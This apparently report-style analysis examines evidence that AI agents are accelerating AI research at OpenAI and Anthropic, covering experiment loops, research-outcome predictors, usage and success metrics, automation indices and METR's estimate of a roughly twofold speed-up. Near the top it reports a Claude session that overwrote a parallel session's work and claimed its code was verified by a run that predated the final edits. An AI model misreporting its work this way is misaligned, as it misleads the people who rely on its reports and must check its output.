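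Ordinary sessions are less impressive than these showcase incidents. For the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic scored transcripts of staff sessions by value and impact, and described examples near the median. In one, Claude built a tool for steering a model's behaviour, ran an experiment with it, fixed a broken grader and reported the results. In another, it translated a set of safety tests into six languages, but overwrote changes that a parallel Claude session had made. It also said that a run had verified its code, but that run came before the final edits, and the user had to insist that it run the finished version. Both sessions saved work, but a similar error that went unnoticed in a training pipeline could waste more work than the agent saved.

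### Automated experiment loops

An automated experiment loop works much like a kernel search, but it aims for a better model instead of faster code. The agent edits the training code, trains a small model and checks its score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a popular example called autoresearch in March 2026. According to techntrek (2026), the agent may edit only the file that contains the model and training procedure, not the files that prepare the data and score the result. Each trial takes about five minutes, so the agent can run around 100 overnight. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. This measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so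 the agent can compare different designs.

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Those 20 changes together sped up training by 11 per cent when applied to a larger but still fairly small model. According to Verdent, which sells coding tools, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each sped up training by about 0.6 per cent, which is too little to justify much of a researcher's time. The agent's advantage was that it could try many changes, including the roughly 680 that didn't help.

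Scores vary by chance, so a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some useless changes over 700 attempts. It may also favour changes that help only in the first five minutes of training. The 11 per cent gain shows that at least some of the improvements carried over to a longer run and a larger model. But frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and nobody has shown that these changes would help them.

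Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve in a similar way to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect things such as harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and closed about half of the gap between that design's test error and the best achievable error. The search itself was automatic, but people designed the environment, started a small search, worked out why results on fresh data lagged behind the score that the system was optimising, and launched a larger search. They then had to fix new compute bottlenecks.

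In April 2026, Anthropic went further and had agents run an open-ended project in AI safety. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap a method recovered between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. For example, if those were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 per cent would have recovered half the gap.

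The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers working for a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people would in a 40-hour week, and their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. A company would probably care more about the price than the difference in hours.

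This is the most impressive of the published loops because the agents had to invent methods, not just adjust existing ones. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company that wanted to use it would have had to do more research at that scale, where experiments are expensive.

### Predicting which ideas will work

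Automated loops can run through hundreds of failed experiments when each takes five minutes on one chip, but not when each occupies thousands of chips for a week. A model that could predict which ideas would work would let a company find more improvements with the same experiment compute.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for predicting which of two research ideas will work better. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and recorded which one had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, the system picked the better idea 77 per cent of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right about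 52 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues had each model judge every pair of ideas twice, with the order reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would have scored 25 per cent. The unmodified models, whose performance Wen and colleagues call no better than random guessing, may therefore have had some ability to predict which ideas would work, though not enough to be useful.

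For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas of natural language processing, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority view of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have got 27. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence that experts find the task hard than that the system is far ahead of them. Researchers inside a company also know much more about their own code and past failures than a short description of an idea can include.

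Ideas in published papers have already survived some selection, and a model might learn to recognise how authors describe the method they favour. Wen and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. The system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it favour them. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, some generated by AI, accuracy was 63.6 per cent. This result matters most for AI research because the answers weren't available online.

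Even 64 per cent accuracy could be valuable. Suppose a company has 100 pairs of ideas, one idea in each pair works, and the company has enough compute to test only one idea from each pair. Choosing at random, it would find 50 working ideas on average. With the system's help it would find 64, or 28 per cent more for the same compute. In practice, both ideas in a pair may fail, and one large success can be worth more than all the others combined. A predictor that favoured safe ideas could therefore increase the number of successes but miss the most valuable one.

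More recent work has made such predictors cheaper and started to test them in use. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at picking the better of two ideas, though the experiments didn't establish how much this would help somebody choose what to work on. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and several universities, tested prediction inside an automated loop, using data from more than 2,600 experiments on pretraining, later training and running finished models. When the predictor could draw on earlier experiments in the same setting, the best improvement the loop found was 15.8 per cent larger in relative terms. When it drew on experience from other settings, the best improvement was 11.6 per cent larger.

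Adding this experience could improve the predictions more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. The experiments averaged about 66 hours on a single chip, which is small for an AI company. Large companies have years of private results from much bigger experiments, including failures that nobody publishes, so their predictors may be considerably better than the published ones. Outsiders cannot check this.

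### Tuning a design and choosing a direction

In most of these successes, as in the tests of agents working alone, people chose the goal and how to score it, and agents then tuned a design or found a new method. Choosing a direction means deciding what to improve, when to abandon that goal, and whether the score still measures anything useful. The boundary between choosing a direction and working within one isn't sharp. Karpathy's agent could change a model's design as well as its settings, but it could not decide that the score was the wrong one.

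Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice and taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

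If a researcher's decisions were an equal mix of the two, Mythos Preview would do better about 42 per cent of the time. It would be a poor replacement for the researcher but could be a useful adviser, if the researcher could recognise the better suggestion. The judging is also a problem, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess the result of the model's suggestion, which nobody had carried out. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore better evidence of improvement than of how often a model's advice would help.

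Anthropic argues that agents could greatly speed up research even without good judgement about directions. Its reasoning is that fundamental new designs, such as the Transformer on which current language models are based, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, and the 20 small gains from autoresearch show how it could work. But someone still has to decide which failures at scale are worth fixing, and those decisions commit far more compute than a five-minute trial. Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5 that its research had accelerated mainly in engineering execution, not research judgement. In external testing, METR found that Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, which is consistent with later tests of judgement by METR and Epoch AI.

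### When a local gain speeds up the next model

An improvement to a test script doesn't necessarily speed up development of the next model. The clearest sign that it matters is adoption in a main training run, because engineers risk an expensive run only on changes they trust. AlphaEvolve's kernel has been adopted in one, but the code from Anthropic's optimisation test has not, and there is no public evidence either way for autoresearch or the alignment project. A company could list the changes in each final training recipe that agents proposed or wrote, and record any it later removed.

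The gain from an adopted change has to be measured on the whole training run, because adoption alone doesn't show its size. If better methods triple effective compute every year, that equals about 110 separate gains of 1 per cent, compounded. One such gain is therefore trivial, but a system that found two a week would nearly double the pace of software progress if the gains were independent of one another. That becomes less likely as agents work on the same few kernels. The company should also subtract the compute used in the search. A 1 per cent saving on a run of 10 million chip-hours is 100,000 chip-hours, and if the agents used 30,000 to find it, the net saving is 0.7 per cent.

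Some of these gains, like the simplification of the TPU circuit, would have come anyway. A company could train a medium-sized model twice, once with all the agents' changes and once with the best recipe people had without them. The difference would show the combined effect of the agents' changes, including any overlap between them. It would still overstate what agents added, because without them the researchers would have spent more time looking for improvements themselves.

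For changes to the training method, the company also has to know whether the gain persists at larger scale, which it can check by testing the same change on models of several sizes. If a change saves 11 per cent of the compute on a small model, 8 per cent on one that uses ten times as much compute and 5 per cent on one that uses a hundred times as much, it may save nothing in a frontier run. If the saving stays at 11 per cent at all three sizes, the company has a good reason to adopt the change, and small experiments become more useful for finding the next improvement.

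## What the companies' own usage records show

AI companies can use logs of their own staff's sessions to see how often agents fail at ordinary work and how much of a researcher's day involves them, which published successes don't show. OpenAI published two reports based on such records, in September and November 2026, and Anthropic has published similar figures. These records cover real work by the people who build frontier models, which outside tests and trials cannot. But the evidence is observational. Nobody assigned the agents at random, and the models, the number of chips and the tasks people handed over were all changing at the same time.

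In November, OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs (such as agent use and researchers' time), process (how the work goes) and outputs (such as code, experiments and the capabilities of the resulting models). In September, it had counted everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its figures cover more than the people who invent training methods.

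### Agent-workdays and spending

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 agent-hours per person per day. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the average in the November report at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, after an elevenfold increase.

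Total running time depends on how agents organise their work. If an agent looking for a bug starts three more to search other files, an hour of searching counts as four agent-hours, even if the extra three find nothing. Speed also distorts the count, because a model that did the same work in half the time would halve the number of agent-workdays.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly researchers use agents. Ten researchers would average 3.1 agent-workdays if one used 22 and the other nine used one each. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Heavy use had spread by the November report, when more than two thirds of researchers typically had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of their day.

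By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, and the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months matches Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI. That pace can't last, because another year of it would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

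Price changes can move these figures without any change in the work. If researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much per token (the fragments of text that models read and write), spending doubles even if the agents write no more. Cheaper tokens reduce the bill for the same work, but encourage people to use agents for less valuable work. Prices may partly explain why median spending quadrupled between August and October while average running time rose by only 84 per cent. Agents may also have written more per hour, or the median researcher may have been catching up with the heavy users who already accounted for much of the average.

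Counting tokens avoids the problem of prices, but tokens can be generated without producing anything useful. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI's legal staff got 13 times as much work done.

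OpenAI has also compared AI use with revenue at other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that revenue per employee had no statistically significant relationship with the number of messages or tokens. But the revenue figures predated the employees' use of ChatGPT, so the comparison couldn't have detected a gain from it.

High spending is some evidence that agents are useful, though it is weak. At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower than the list price, but it could use the chips that run the agents to serve paying customers or run experiments instead. Its managers presumably think the agents are worth more than those other uses.

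### How OpenAI classifies success

A success rate comes closer to measuring useful work. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether an agent had done what a researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish and those on which the classifier was uncertain, and it left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

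According to the November report, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

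Leaving out tasks whose outcomes the classifier can't determine could make these rates too high. For example, if agents succeeded at 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes and 15 of 50 with unclear ones, the published rate would be 46 per cent but the true rate would be 41 per cent. Tasks with unclear outcomes are also likely to need judgement, such as planning a line of research, so the published rates may mostly describe work that is easy to check.

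OpenAI's estimates of task length may also be too high. If they overestimate by as much as the AI judge that METR's Amy Deng tested, many of the "two-to-four-hour" tasks take people only an hour or two. A constant bias would have little effect on the trend, but it would make agents look more capable than they are at any given date.

These two bands give a rough version of METR's time-horizon curve for OpenAI's own work. If typical tasks in the bands take three and six hours, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, and by October it was about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. These estimates are very approximate because each curve has only two points, and the March figure lies outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that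 agents are also improving quickly on real research tasks, though from a much lower level than on METR's.

Anthropic reports a much higher success rate for its own sessions. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended problems, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic uses a different judge and sorts tasks by difficulty, from trivial to open-ended, instead of by hours. The gap between 76 and 46 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of which company's agents are better.

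The time an agent saves also depends on how long a researcher takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher redoes it from scratch whenever the agent fails. With OpenAI's success rates, the speed-up would be:

| Type of task | Unaided success | 20 minutes to delegate and check | One hour to delegate and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
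| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 1.2 times | 0.9 times |

If the agent succeeds 25 per cent of the time and checking takes an hour, delegation slows the researcher down. These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because researchers can often repair a failed attempt. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI counted these interventions but not how long they took, and although a one-line correction takes almost no time, finding the agent's mistake could take an afternoon and cancel out the time saved by delegating.

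### When researchers delegate different tasks

The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. The large difference between types of work makes this a serious problem. In the following invented example, researchers delegate only two types of task, and agents are no better at either in October than they were in March:

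| | Success rate in both months | Share of tasks in March | Share of tasks in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 10% | 40% |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 90% | 60% |
| Overall success rate | | 30% | 47% |

The overall rate rises by 16 percentage points (before rounding) even though the agents' abilities haven't changed. OpenAI reported a rise of 23 points for two-to-four-hour tasks. Some shift of this kind did occur. OpenAI reported in September that agents' work on monitoring runs and technical help had grown notably between January and August, whereas research and infrastructure code had dominated in January.

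A change in the mix can also hide progress. Suppose that agents then improve by ten percentage points on both types of task, and researchers respond by giving them more of the difficult type, so that monitoring falls from 40 to 20 per cent of tasks. The overall success rate would drop from 47 to 46 per cent. OpenAI says that researchers now delegate more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the rate in this way. Sorting tasks by estimated length partly corrects for this, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

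OpenAI could largely correct for this by calculating a separate success rate for each type of task and combining the rates in the same proportions every month. It could also give each new model the same few hundred requests saved from March. That test would miss kinds of work that researchers began delegating later, so OpenAI would need both measures.

### Support requests and researchers' complaints

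Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report is that researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments. One team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the requests.

This measure has an advantage over counting tokens, because agents can't lower the number of requests just by producing more text. Researchers were also writing more code and running more experiments, which would normally lead to more requests for help. But better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could explain some of the decline, and researchers may sometimes accept an agent's wrong answer that a colleague would have corrected. The records also don't show what colleagues used to learn from these conversations. One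 Anthropic employee described each favour Claude replaces as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

High-level planning remained a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, but token counts are a poor measure of planning. An agent's one-paragraph recommendation to abandon a training method could change a team's work for a month, yet it would add far fewer tokens than the thousands of lines of code needed to test the method. Records of which decisions researchers made on an agent's advice would be more informative.

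OpenAI's interviews for the November report address this question more directly. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas interviewers asked about from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. That would be a more important change than any rise in token use, because it affects what researchers try rather than how quickly they code it. But the account relies on a few people's memories, and "helped generate" could describe anything from proposing an idea to making a useful graph for somebody else's idea.

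OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is within the 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work that technical workers reported in METR's survey, and far below the roughly twelvefold increase that some Anthropic staff report informally. The question was hypothetical, and the answer may be too low if people imagined that they would otherwise keep an older agent. It may also reflect the disruption of losing colleagues who know the project. Even so, asking people what they would give up seems to produce lower estimates than asking how much faster they work.

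### Experiments and merged code

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026. In August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, even though a security incident had led OpenAI to pause some training that summer. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. If the company doubled its compute for experiments and researchers ran twice as many experiments of the same size, the added compute could account for the whole increase.

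Agents can also raise the number of experiments by making them easier to launch. A researcher who once tested only the ten most promising ideas each month might now test thirty. If the first ten yield two improvements and the next twenty yield one more, experiments have tripled but improvements have risen by only half. Outsiders could detect this only if OpenAI published the number of experiments by size, the compute they used, and how many led to a change in a main model.

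Code is even easier to produce in large amounts. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, so if Claude wrote 80 per cent of the total, the remaining 20 per cent was still 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024, before Claude wrote much of the code. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did then. Anthropic says the remainder includes some of Claude's code that its system fails to identify, as well as code generated automatically by other software. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80 per cent.

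A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. An engineer who writes 100 useful lines a day and has an agent add 900 lines of disposable code gets 90 per cent of their code from AI, but does little more useful work than before. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive with 90 per cent of code written by AI, because agents make low-value code so easy to produce. The share also stops being informative as it approaches 100 per cent, because it could barely change over the next year even if agents became much more useful.

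Output per engineer has no such ceiling, but longer code and unnecessary projects can inflate it. Code production has also surged outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion code commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the earlier rate, which doesn't mean software is improving 14 times as fast. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding. It also says the extra code has made human review a bottleneck, so some of the time saved writing code is spent checking it.

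What happens after an agent finishes is often more revealing. OpenAI has agents investigate changes that slow down ChatGPT. This is maintenance rather than AI research, but Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) describes what became of the work at each stage:

| Stage | Number over about three months |
|---|---|
| Investigations | More than 1,700 |
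| Cause found | More than 600 |
| Fix proposed | About 400 |
| Shipped fix influenced by or matching an agent's suggestion | About 50 |
| Agent's own code shipped exactly as written | About 15 |

Fewer than one investigation in a hundred led to OpenAI shipping the agent's code unchanged. This understates the agents' usefulness, because a correct diagnosis saves an engineer time even if the engineer writes the fix, and many investigations may have been of false alarms. But reporting only the 1,700 investigations would be very misleading. Research organisations could publish a similar breakdown for experiments, from the ideas agents propose to the changes that reach a training run.

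### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research is automated, including work that involves no code, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The paper also includes measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. The automation index uses Epoch AI's levels. At level 4, the model does most of a task from a broad request, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the task. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

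According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and documents, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where people and AI work closely together, but none was at level 5, where AI works entirely by itself.

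The index weights tasks by how much human working time they take, so agents can't raise it just by writing more code. But using level 4 as the threshold can make steady progress look sudden. If 100 equally weighted tasks were spread evenly between levels 3 and 4, with none quite at 4, an improvement of about a quarter of a level on every task would raise the share at level 4 from zero to about 26 per cent. Reporting the average level alongside the headline figure would help. The index also relies on Claude models to rate Claude's role, a weakness Anthropic could reduce by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

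Even if the figure of 26 per cent is accurate, the labour uplift could vary widely. If the weights reflect how long the work would take by hand, and the tasks Claude leads now take people no time at all, the uplift from those tasks alone is 1.35. The gains on the other tasks matter more. If people instead do the level 3 work twice as fast and the level 4 work ten times as fast, with no gain on the remaining tenth, the uplift is about 2.2. Choosing between such figures would require Anthropic to publish how much time people still spend on tasks at each level.

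### Has OpenAI built a research intern?

In September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had described the September goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of that length. "Autonomous" suggests less supervision than "under human direction", so OpenAI seems to have met an easier goal than the one described in March.

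Success on short, well-defined tasks is well documented, but there is less evidence for tasks that take a few days. The longest tasks for which OpenAI gives a figure in the September text take four to eight hours, at most one working day, and more than half of the successful ones needed human intervention. Extending the rough curve for October to a three-day task of 24 working hours gives an unaided success rate of about 18 per cent. An agent with a researcher's help would presumably do better. METR's 27-hour horizon, which is more than three working days, also supports OpenAI's claim, but METR's tasks are cleaner than most research.

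OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help a researcher may give, so a system that finished one in five three-day tasks after frequent corrections would satisfy it. The claim is probably true by that definition, but it doesn't mean that a researcher can hand over several days of work and rely on getting back a usable result, as many people would expect with a good intern.

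A stricter definition could require an agent to complete at least half of a random sample of three-day tasks, with no more than an hour of a researcher's time on each. Outside reviewers could check this from session logs and a few timed human attempts. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, needs a definition with the same kind of numbers. The company says this system will also work under human supervision, which could mean approving a plan once a week or correcting the agent every hour.

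## Whether AI capabilities are now improving faster, and whether AI is the cause

If agents have sped up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. Records of staff sessions can't show this, because a company could run many more experiments without getting a better model any sooner. Researchers therefore score each new model and check whether the trend in scores has become steeper. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up since late 2025, perhaps by a factor of two. How much of that is due to AI is much less certain, and the company has withheld most of the best evidence.

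### How a capabilities index works

No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail almost every question on a hard test and recent models solve almost every question on an easy one. A capabilities index combines results from many tests into one scale that can cover several years. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

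Such indices rest on item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies it to a set of mathematics tests:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit the test results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

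Suppose there are two tests with difficulties of 0 and 2, and *a* is 1 for both. Three successive models would score as follows:

| Ability of the model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

Each model is two units better than the last, but on the easy test the second gain looks much smaller because the scores are near 100 per cent. The index corrects for this, but the correction becomes fragile when models score near 100 per cent on every test. If the easy test were the only one, a score of 98 per cent would mean an ability of 3.9, and 99 per cent would mean 4.6. A few faulty questions could produce that difference, which is about a third of the gain from one model to the next.

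The scale also has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Stretching the whole scale evenly wouldn't affect a comparison between two periods, but stretching only the top would. If an analyst assumes larger gaps in difficulty between the hardest tests, recent gains look larger while older ones stay the same, so progress seems to have accelerated more.

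### Estimating a change of pace

The simplest method of measuring acceleration is to choose a break date, fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divide the second slope by the first. The result depends heavily on choices that seem minor. In an invented example, a company's best model scores 100 in month 0, then 107, 112, 115, 125 and 135 at six-month intervals. The model that scores 135 is unreleased, and the best public model at that point scores 131.

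| Period before the break | Period after the break | Points per year, before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | Months 18–30 | 10 and 20 | 2.0 |
| Months 6–18 | Months 18–30 | 8 and 20 | 2.5 |
| Months 0–12 | Months 12–30 | 12 and 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Months 0–18 | Months 18–30, public models only | 10 and 16 | 1.6 |

The company slowed down between months 12 and 18. Starting the baseline later gives that slow period more weight in the baseline and makes the acceleration look larger. Moving the break to month 12 puts the slow period after the break and makes most of the acceleration disappear. Choosing the break because the chart seems to bend there also tends to exaggerate the acceleration.

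A single large jump can look like a lasting change of pace. If the last three scores were 115, 130 and 135, the fitted line would still rise by 20 points a year and the ratio would still be 2, even though the company had made one unusually large gain and then returned to its old pace of ten points a year. Only the scores of later models could distinguish a jump from a lasting change. By month 36, the best score would be about 140 after a single jump and 145 if the faster pace had continued.

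### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure this at a frontier company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

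*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list of what it saw: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not ask to try those models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

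One of the more useful items was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. An unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor, so a chart based on release dates can miss months of progress.

METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much.

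The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without it, readers can't see how fast Anthropic's training methods have improved, or whether the gains came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also can't check METR's statement, reported by Lorica, that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even the full data might not settle these questions, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

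METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also needs companies' goodwill for future access, and notes that criticising redactions could put that goodwill at risk. As Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in appearing to speed up. But during the assessment its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration also invites regulation. These interests don't all favour the same conclusion, and the redactions are a bigger reason for caution than any of them.

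### About twice as fast

METR's main statistical result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The company would then have made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR reports several figures, which cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
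| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out an acceleration of only 10 per cent (a factor of 1.1), even though that is well outside the confidence interval.

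METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The other companies' high scores could then make the tests look easier than they are, and Anthropic would get too little credit for its progress on them. One comparison on a small set of tasks gives the second explanation some support. In Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

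The overall judgement covers "well-specified tasks" and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani shorten this to twice as fast as "a year earlier", a different baseline that could give a different answer, as in the example of the invented company. Most of METR's team agreed with the judgement. It also rests on evidence other than benchmarks, much of it redacted.

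Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. It added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private numbers, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. (METR's companion review also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states.)

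The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. Newer internal models make that harder to argue because they continue the steeper line. They also raise the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. METR likewise thought the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible than a single jump.

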